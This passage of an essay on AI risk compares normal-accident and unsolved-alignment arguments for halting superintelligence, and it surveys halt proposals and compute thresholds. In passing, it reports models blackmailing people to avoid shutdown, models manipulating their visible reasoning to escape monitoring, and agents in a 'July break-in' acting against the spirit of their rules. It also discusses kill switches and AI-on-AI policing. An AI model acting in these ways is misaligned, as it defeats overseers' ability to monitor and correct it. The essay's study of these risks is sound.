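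The restraint has held so far. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that they believe all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. They report that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a call against it after a meeting in February 2025, again at Asilomar. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (July 2026) also found no group known to be working on it, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) put the possible arrival of mirror life ten to thirty years away.

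There is less agreement on what else to forbid. Biologists disagree most about the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins in living cells. It would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, followed by stronger government action. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. A ban under the Biological Weapons Convention is also under discussion.

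David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria because these drugs don't depend on handedness. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater threat. If he is right, mirror life doesn't belong in Perrow's "abandon" corner. But antibiotics would help patients more than wild plants and animals, and when the benefits are this small, a serious doubt about safety is enough to justify waiting. The *Science* paper leaves room for reconsidering if compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary.

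Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience offers little help with mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that there may be few reliable early warnings, and that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. People who fear superintelligence make nearly the same argument.

The scientists could recommend abandoning mirror life because almost nobody had to give anything up. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the *Science* paper, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. Mirror life would also be expensive to create. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites an estimate that creating it within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which took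 about 13 years and almost $3.8 billion. A few funders can therefore stop the work by refusing to pay for it.

Superintelligence resembles mirror life in that nobody depends on it yet and a single failure could be irreversible. But its supporters expect enormous benefits, and rich companies are already paying for the research. A recommendation to abandon it would therefore meet far more resistance, even if the danger were equally great.

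Oehm also warns against drawing a line just before the final bad outcome, because a small breach then puts everyone at risk. For AI, his advice would mean stopping somewhere short of superintelligence, perhaps at AI research that runs without human review. That line would leave more room for error, but it would also require developers to give up more, since they want automated research for many purposes besides building a superintelligence.

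## Deciding whether the reason is unavoidable accidents or unsolved science

Someone who wants developers to stop short of superintelligence may have either of two reasons. Perrow's is that failures in a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw, even if engineers understand every part. The other, the science-first argument, is that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI safe, so even a perfect organization would fail, and developers should stop until someone does. People easily confuse the two because both currently support stopping.

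### The premises side by side

| Question | Perrow's argument | Science-first argument |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the danger start? | In combinations of small failures, often in parts that engineers understand well | In an AI whose aims nobody knows how to set or check |
| Why can't a good organization prevent it? | It cannot fully combine central control with freedom to improvise | It has no reliable method to follow, however careful its staff are |
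| Would better science help? | Partly, but nobody can foresee every combination | Yes, it would remove the reason for stopping |
| How bad is the worst case? | Catastrophic, above all for bystanders and future generations | Irreversible, so nobody can learn from it |
| What would society have to bear? | Going without the technology, perhaps for good | Going without it until the research succeeds |

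The last row shows an advantage of the science-first argument. Its supporters need to show only that society can do without the technology for a while, whereas Perrow has to show that society can do without it permanently. But they also have to assume, as Perrow does not, that researchers can find the missing knowledge in a reasonable time. If nobody ever finds it, the wait becomes permanent and society loses as much as it would by abandoning the technology.

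Perrow's argument also requires a system with many interacting parts, whereas the science-first argument could apply to a single AI that was capable enough and had the wrong aims.

### What high-reliability engineering requires

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops the science-first argument in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do broadly what a capable person can. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues worked on missile guidance systems and on a component of the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early-stage design and says he is not really an expert on reliability.

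His colleagues began with a specification of what the device should do in every situation that mattered. They knew the environment it would work in, including temperatures, vibrations and any adversaries. Their models predicted the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its components, and allowed for some components failing. They then ran tests that produced many measurements instead of just a pass or fail, and compared the results with the predictions. If a device passed but its measurements didn't match the predictions, the engineers knew that their model had left something out.

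Careful assembly, inspections and the study of near misses supplemented all this. The aircraft carriers that the Berkeley researchers studied had the same advantage, since their crews flew aircraft that other people had already specified, modelled and tested.

To show why these methods don't yet work for AGI, Byrnes imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. A sensor's specification can state what it must measure, how often and with how much noise. Nobody could have written a similar specification for Bezos's work in 1994, because Amazon's later businesses included cloud computing, which did not yet exist in its modern form. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody had thought to specify.

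The AI's environment would be just as hard to define, because the AI would work for years in a world that other AIs were changing faster than people could follow.

The lack of predictive models is the most serious gap. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, which is how a model carries what it learned in training into new situations. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. An admission from someone in his position counts for more than the same complaint from a critic.

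Without such models, a test can show only that an AI behaved well under the conditions of the test. Staff can't detect a problem by comparing its behaviour with a prediction. Pachocki adds that OpenAI's main check on its own methods, reading the reasoning that models write out, is becoming less dependable. The models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

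The Parker Solar Probe team could test their component for heat and radiation in a laboratory, but it had to work the first time it entered the Sun's atmosphere, and it did. Byrnes expects AGI to face a similar first trial when AIs can spread around the world, invent new technology and take power that people cannot recover. R, the time people need to stop or reverse a change, would then have no upper limit. The science-first argument therefore contains an extreme version of Perrow's tight coupling, though its supporters seldom describe it that way.

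The probe is also a reason for hope because it shows that people can get something right on the first attempt if they understand it well enough. Byrnes does not think safe AGI is impossible. He suggests that a specification might describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write or test one.

### Achiam's case for established practice

Joshua Achiam disagrees with much of this. In 2021 he called the wholesale rejection of safety practices from other fields "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he urged AI safety researchers to write a real specification, with hundreds of pages setting out behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. He later led OpenAI's mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees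 elsewhere and made Achiam its chief futurist.

Developers have since done much of what he asked for. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT consists of writing a specification, which grows as the models become more capable. According to Pachocki, rewarding a model for following such a document can work very well in the average case. Another reader recommended Leveson's methods, which require engineers to specify only the outcomes they want to prevent. Engineers can therefore forbid an AI Bezos to break the law without predicting what it will invent.

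Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to guarantee even that. He argues that a capable AI that obeys only the letter of its rules will find a gap, however long the list is. If it obeys their spirit, it would need only a single rule against doing bad things, and the other 299 pages would add nothing. He overstates this, because examples can teach the spirit of a rule, as past cases teach lawyers what a statute means. Still, the July break-in supports his concern. By Pachocki's account, the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people to gain access but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

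Another suggestion was to make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks first, as engineers do with car parts. Byrnes answers that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail nearly every time in cold rain. He thinks language models are much better at repeating a task under familiar conditions than at coping with unfamiliar ones.

Other readers would accept that some AIs will misbehave and design systems that tolerate it. If 99.9 percent of the AIs in a data centre are sound, they could police the rest, much as a good institution copes with a few bad employees. This works only if the AIs fail independently, which copies of one model don't do. A switch that cuts the power to a data centre is more promising because engineers can specify and test it with ordinary methods. But it helps only if somebody knows when to use it and the AI isn't already running somewhere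 else.

Achiam's position is convincing for current products. Established precautions would probably have prevented the July break-in, and developers that neglect them have no excuse. Byrnes accepts this much, but he faults OpenAI and its rivals, not the researchers Achiam criticized. He considers high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for AGI and thinks these companies are racing ahead without it.

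### Learning one release at a time

Developers also argue that they can gain the missing knowledge by building AI in small steps. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to imagine AGI as a sudden event and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

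OpenAI gave an example on July 20, 2026, at about the time its staff were tracing the Hugging Face break-in to their own tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the tests before deployment had missed. Staff paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. This is how learning from experience should work, and theory alone might not have revealed those failures. OpenAI could learn this way because the failures did little harm and staff could still switch the model off.

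MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that a decent chance of extinction is a reason to wait until someone knows how to prevent it. Byrnes compares gradual development to testing whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by exploding one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. Surviving the smaller explosions is poor evidence that the full-sized bomb would be safe.

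The comparison leaves out that physicists could record temperatures in a small explosion and use their theory to calculate what a larger one would do. Small steps are therefore informative if a theory connects one step to the next, and AI researchers lack such a theory. Small steps also don't limit the total risk by themselves. If developers reach superintelligence in twenty releases, each with a 1 percent chance of an irreversible failure, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. That risk falls only if developers learn from recoverable failures how to prevent irreversible ones.

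Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People could still read and understand that AI's work, and it could then solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Anthropic's models already write nearly all of his team's research code, so he expects the handover of research to AI to be gradual.

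His colleague Evan Hubinger supports the plan in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) but doubts that it is enough. Developers also have to align the automated researcher, which may already require solving some of the hard problems, and a race may leave too little time for its work. A reader of Leike's essay added that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model might all make the same mistakes. Gradual deployment is a good way to deal with failures that people can see and survive, but Leike's plan extends it to failures they couldn't see by relying on an AI whose judgement nobody can fully check.

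### When a reasonable belief is wrong

John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological failure, describes a kind of accident that links Perrow's argument with the science-first one. He calls it an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a reasonable scientific or engineering belief that turned out to be false. His main example in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant was killed and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

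Boeing had prepared for ruptures. Straps divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels so that a tear would open one panel and stop, and the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers drove blades into a pressurized section, and the skin tore as they had predicted. They also pressurized and depressurized part of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's design life, without causing major cracks.

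But they did this with a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old, had badly bonded joints and flew in salt air. Salt water seeped between the metal sheets, and tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets suddenly joined into a crack longer than 40 inches. Official investigators criticized the airline's maintenance, and Downer accepts that some readers will prefer that explanation. His general point, which doesn't depend on this case, is that testers can control only a limited number of the unlimited factors that might matter.

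*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) uses the example of a bacterium that a German company engineered to turn crop waste into alcohol. Initial safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in soil with living microbes, wheat growing in that soil died within two weeks. People still dispute how close the bacterium came to release. An AI test on an isolated computer may have a similar flaw, because it leaves out the other AIs the system will interact with.

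Unlike normal accidents, epistemic accidents are more likely in innovative systems than in complex ones, and a frontier model is always innovative. They also tend to recur until someone corrects the false belief behind them. Other 737s would probably have failed as Aloha's did if engineers had not learned from that accident, whereas the exact sequence at Three Mile Island might never happen again, and engineers learned little about valves from it.

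Perrow had already allowed for some ignorance by making "limited understanding" one of his marks of complexity. Anyone using those marks should therefore avoid counting the missing science of AI twice, once in the score for complexity and again as a separate reason to stop. Downer notes that this mark covers only processes that engineers know they don't understand. An epistemic accident happens where engineers think they do understand the process.

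By this distinction, a disaster with superintelligence today would hardly be an epistemic accident, because developers have no well-founded belief in its safety that could turn out to be false. Such an accident becomes possible once researchers think they have solved alignment. They might then build a superintelligence based on a theory that had passed every test they could devise, as Boeing's theory had, and was still false. Downer attributes the safety of modern airliners largely to tens of millions of flights in very similar aircraft, and to engineers who learned from each crash. AI researchers would have no chance to learn in this way if the first accident killed everyone.

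### Four combinations of science and organization

The table compares what the two arguments imply if researchers solve alignment, if an organization becomes able to run superintelligence, or if both happen. Alignment counts as solved if developers can make an AI reliably pursue the intended aims and have good grounds for predicting its behaviour where they can't test it. An organization counts as able if it meets the conditions for high reliability well enough that the remaining risk of accidents is tolerable. The table assumes that society can bear to go without superintelligence.

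| | No organization able to run it | An organization able to run it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment unsolved** | Perrow: abandon. Science-first: halt. | Perrow: restrict, because his special reason for despair is gone. Science-first: halt, because good staff can't correct aims they can't check. |
| **Alignment solved** | Perrow: keep the halt if an accident could still be catastrophic. Science-first: lift it. | Perrow: restrict or tolerate. Science-first: lift the halt. |

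The top left cell describes the present. Leike, Hubinger and Pachocki all work for leading developers, and none of them thinks anyone has solved alignment for systems much smarter than people. No company racing to build such systems meets the conditions for high reliability either. Supporters of Perrow and supporters of the science-first argument can therefore sign the same call to stop building superintelligence without wanting today's chat models withdrawn.

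The top right cell may be impossible for superintelligence, because high reliability requires deep knowledge of the technology, and an organization that didn't know what its AI was aiming at would lack that knowledge. The combination is more realistic for weaker systems, which a careful company might run safely behind strict limits without fully understanding them.

Perrow's argument and the science-first argument differ in the bottom left cell. Suppose that during a heat wave one aligned AI runs a region's power grid, another its data centres and a third its hospitals. The grid's AI asks large users to cut their demand. The data centres' AI responds by shutting down some machines, including the ones the hospitals' AI had just switched to as a backup. Patients die, although each AI has done what its owner wanted. Perrow expected accidents of this kind, but the science-first argument gives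 no reason to keep a halt because of them.

Whether Perrow should still support a halt once alignment is solved depends on how large the remaining accidents could become. Solving alignment would weaken his case. Developers would understand their systems better and could find faults sooner, which shortens R. Aligned agents would also stop looking for ways around safeguards, so failures would again have to coincide by chance. And superintelligence would become more valuable, because people could expect to get the benefits, so they would give up more by going without it. If the worst remaining accident was a regional disaster, aligned superintelligence would probably fall under "restrict" on Perrow's chart. To keep it under "abandon", he would need to show a credible way that well-meaning AIs could accidentally cause something close to extinction. The best candidate is an epistemic accident,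 in which the theory of alignment was wrong.

Supporters of the science-first argument may also have other reasons to keep a halt in place. Byrnes thinks that even if the science were solved, AI companies would lack the ability, culture and time to apply it. Misuse would also remain a danger, and neither argument covers it. Leike observes that the techniques that make a model better behaved could easily produce a malicious one.

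### Safety culture without the science

If the science-first argument is right, a good safety culture can't make superintelligence safe, but it can still determine whether a company admits what it doesn't know. Collman and colleagues compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it can't yet detect. They found that most of the safety policies published by early 2025 covered the first task best and largely left out the last. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments on the ground that nobody yet understood persuasion well enough.

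Oil companies instead assume that they have missed something, according to Collman and colleagues, and investigate accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into documented ones. A former refinery engineer adds, in an essay for MIRI, that mature industries don't begin an operation if they can't guarantee its safety to the required standard. Someone who accepts the science-first argument should judge an AI company's culture mainly by whether the company would follow that rule. Excellent procedures for known risks could even do harm if they led managers to believe that the unknown ones were under control.

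Perrow's argument gives safety culture the more ordinary value of reducing the number of accidents for as long as people run the technology. That includes the existing models and agents that a halt on superintelligence would leave in use. This benefit doesn't depend on any breakthrough, so the unsolved science doesn't justify a company switching off its monitors.

### Research during a halt

On the science-first argument, the purpose of a halt is research, so its supporters have to say what researchers would work on. Some of that work may require more capable models. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Pachocki likewise reports that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. Training from human feedback was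 key to the first AI assistants, and monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only with models that reason in writing. A halt on more capable models might therefore slow the research needed to end the halt.

This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers today have far more capable models to study, and those models can do much of the work. Hubinger recommends research that could continue on them, including interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, and work with "model organisms". These are models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way to check whether their methods detect and correct the fault. Making them requires some training, so a ban on all training would stop useful work as well as dangerous work. An unknown number of problems may still require more capable models than exist today.

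If Perrow's argument is right, engineers need to do different research, on how to loosen coupling, isolate agents and get the benefits of superintelligence from specialised systems. Little of this research requires a frontier model. It would also be useful if alignment turned out to be unsolvable, so a government unsure which argument is right has good reason to fund both kinds of research.

### Anthropic's scenarios

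In 2023 Anthropic took a position that depended on how difficult alignment turned out to be. It described three kinds of scenario.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and work on misuse and social disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
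| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm so that nobody builds one |

Anthropic said that in a "near-pessimistic" case it might work towards halting AI progress while researchers concentrated on safety. This is a conditional form of the science-first argument. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and concluded that people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic world until they had sufficient evidence otherwise.

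Much of the evidence since then looks encouraging. Leike describes audits in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Misbehaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, common in earlier models, fell to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests. Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned. He has also lowered his estimate of the chance that training a model to predict text will by itself produce a catastrophic problem, from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent.

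Neither concludes that the world is in the optimistic scenario. Both stress that people can still read and understand what models do. Hubinger worries most about training AIs to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for instance by running a business, because this rewards gaining resources and power. In early 2024 he gave this danger a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 he wrote that developers had done too little such training to find out. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a middle view, that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

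By September 2026 Pachocki had gone further. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Anthropic had meanwhile become less ready to act on its own condition, and a conditional position is worth little if the company can no longer afford to act when the condition is met. Its safety policy once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had removed this promise by March 2025. In February 2026 the company also gave up its commitments to pause unilaterally.

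### What counts as evidence

Given the warning about pessimistic worlds, good behaviour by today's models is only weak evidence that the world is an easy one. Suppose someone thinks an easy world and a hard one are equally likely. If today's models have a 90 percent chance of passing their tests in the easy world and an 80 percent chance in the hard one, a pass raises the probability of the easy world only from 50 to about 53 percent. Passing many similar tests adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same hidden flaw could explain all the passes.

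A successful prediction can be much stronger evidence. Suppose researchers predict how a new training method will affect a model in a new kind of situation. If they would be right 90 percent of the time with a sound theory and 10 percent of the time without one, a single success raises the chance that the theory is sound from 50 to 90 percent. Hubinger expects developers to need roughly this kind of evidence once they can no longer check a model's alignment directly. They would have to trust a training method because it had worked on model organisms, where they knew the right answer.

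Perrow's argument depends on whether careful companies still have serious accidents. Successful predictions about a single model would do little to answer that question, because they don't show how thousands of models will interact.

Downer raises a problem for anyone who wants a halt to last until the science is finished: no test can be known to represent the real world perfectly, so no theory of alignment will ever be certain. He wrote in his earlier paper that if people refused to fly until they had settled every doubt, they would never fly. Supporters of the science-first argument therefore have to name a standard of evidence short of certainty. Otherwise their temporary halt would never end, and they would also have to defend Perrow's harder premise that society can do without superintelligence permanently.

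## Matching the verdict to proposals to halt AI development

Supporters of a temporary halt need an exit condition, meaning what must be true before the halt ends. Four prominent proposals to halt or slow frontier AI existed by December 2026, and their exit conditions differ considerably. A ban that ends once researchers succeed is not abandonment in Perrow's sense, because he objected to accidents that would continue even after engineers understood every part.

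### Four proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the shortest proposal in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. It doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to determine whether a consensus exists.

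Scher, Abecassis and their MIRI colleagues tried to fill that gap by drafting a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The treaty would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable but let people keep using the models they have.

In September 2026 two progressive American lawmakers, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

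Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and he expects progress to seem fast even then. He published the essay on September 12, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

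| Proposal | What stops | Ground | How long | Exit condition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No agreement that it would be safe, and no public consent | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Left open |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | Unsolved alignment | Possibly decades | A proven science of alignment, controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption |
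| Sanders bill: the ban | Superintelligence | Companies are losing control of systems they do not understand | Permanently | None | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for firms |
| Sanders bill: the pause | Other advanced AI | The same | Until the new agency is ready | A working agency with rules and a process for reviewing models | The same |
| Amodei's slowdown | Nothing outright | Risk prevention is falling behind | No fixed period | Prevention keeps up with capabilities | Legislation and voluntary steps |

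None of these is in force. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages that begin with openness between governments. Sanders and Casar's bill did not yet have a number when they unveiled it on September 23, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company also plans to let outside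 evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as its own risk assessors.

Another proposal, a bill before the U.S. Senate (2026) that Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ban on superintelligence drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, but as a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked for less than any of these proposals. They signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

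In the *Statement* (2026) he issued as president of the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre asks every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Both therefore want a limit well short of superintelligence, though Kaplan's leaves room for automated research that people supervise.

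### What the Sanders bill would ban

A ban needs a definition that an inspector can apply. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is broader than the one most writers use, which covers only AI far beyond human ability. Existing models match people at a wide range of tasks, so a strict regulator could conclude that several companies are selling superintelligence now.

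The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for it directly, so the agency would have to infer it from lesser abilities. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban a list of such "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Taken literally, a ban on the capacity to deceive people would rule out nearly every capable chat model.

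Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. For that to be true, the new agency would have to read the definition more narrowly than its wording suggests. If it did, the bill would divide AI much as Perrow's chart divides technologies. Society would abandon superintelligence, restrict advanced systems by requiring federal approval before deployment, and tolerate the rest.

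### How MIRI's agreement works

MIRI's draft avoids the problem of definition by regulating things that inspectors can count. AI companies train models on specialised chips, and the size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The draft bans runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international agreements, also lists a MIRI limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful one.

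Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows what size of training run would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Several models near the frontier in 2025 would have exceeded the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

To enforce the thresholds, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Governments would trace them through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors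 would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. They would need physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do the checking.

A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half an H100's top speed at low precision, sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10^16. Someone with a hidden cluster of this size could break the monitoring rule, at 10^22 operations, in about a week. Breaking the outright ban, at 10^24, would take them almost two years unless they linked several clusters together.

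The draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It makes exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

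These measures can reveal a secret project but cannot stop a government that openly withdraws. The coalition would respond to a withdrawal by beginning with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then try other ways to disrupt the work. How well this succeeds depends on how much time the coalition has to act. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that withdrew could start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries destroyed their chips and factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others much longer to react. They accepted the shorter warning so that people could keep using existing AI.

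### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

The thresholds measure the size of a training run, but a developer with better methods can get more capability from a run of the same size. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Some gains come suddenly. According to the same research, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

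Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. This makes it harder to limit AI development by capping operations, and harder for inspectors to judge a training run from outside the building.

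Suppose a frontier model takes 10^26 operations to train today, which is 100 times MIRI's limit. If the computation needed for the same capability falls to a third each year, it drops to the limit after log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. After another 4.2 years it reaches 10^22 operations, below which nobody monitors training. If it falls to a sixth each year instead, each step takes about 2.6 years. Even at the slower rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 59,000 over a ten-year halt, so an unmonitored run of about 10^22 operations would match one of about 6 × 10^26 today.

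Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and they acknowledge that their thresholds could not sustain one without the ban on research. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Kaplan's statement therefore counts against a cap on its own and in favour of the research ban, the most controversial part of MIRI's draft.

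Governments' ability to enforce the research ban is less certain now than when MIRI wrote the draft. Inspectors can find a building full of chips much more easily than they can detect an idea. Counting the people with the right skills also helps less as AI agents take over their work, and Anthropic reports that AI has begun to automate more of AI development. The draft would let such agents keep running because it controls training but allows use. Scher and colleagues anticipated that if developers trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, by more intrusive means.

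Looser caps are less effective. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set numerical thresholds, and two of those prohibit training only above 10^27 operations. Neither would have stopped any of the Claude models that Kaplan mentions. Both would require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 operations, which might have covered some of them.

Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers who have less of it can run fewer of the experiments that produce better algorithms. This suggests limiting a company's total use of computing power instead of the size of each run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for such a limit. It would count nearly everything a company does to make models more capable, and exempt some safety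 work and product development. Westover and Sheffield would count unclear cases too, because they expect companies to try to relabel their work. A limit of this kind would restrain a company that runs thousands of small experiments more than MIRI's cap on single runs would.

Pachocki has suggested measuring the models themselves by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. Unlike a cap on operations, a loss limit would apply to a model that had improved through better algorithms. But Kaplan points out that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep to its limit and still produce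 a much more capable agent.

### Accidents or science

MIRI's draft is the clearest case of the science-first argument, since its main reason for a halt is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Its suggested exit conditions begin with an alignment field that has solved problems reliably for years and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. But they also include an organizational condition, that development proceed with due caution in a single project under global monitoring. MIRI would therefore keep the halt if alignment were solved but several companies were still racing each other, whereas a purely scientific exit condition would end it. Perrow would still want to know whether even that single project could rule out system accidents.

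The October 2025 statement also rests mainly on unsolved science, but its second condition, strong public support, would give a say to the bystanders Perrow worried about, though not to future generations. If researchers agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want it, the ban would continue for a reason unrelated to accidents or alignment.

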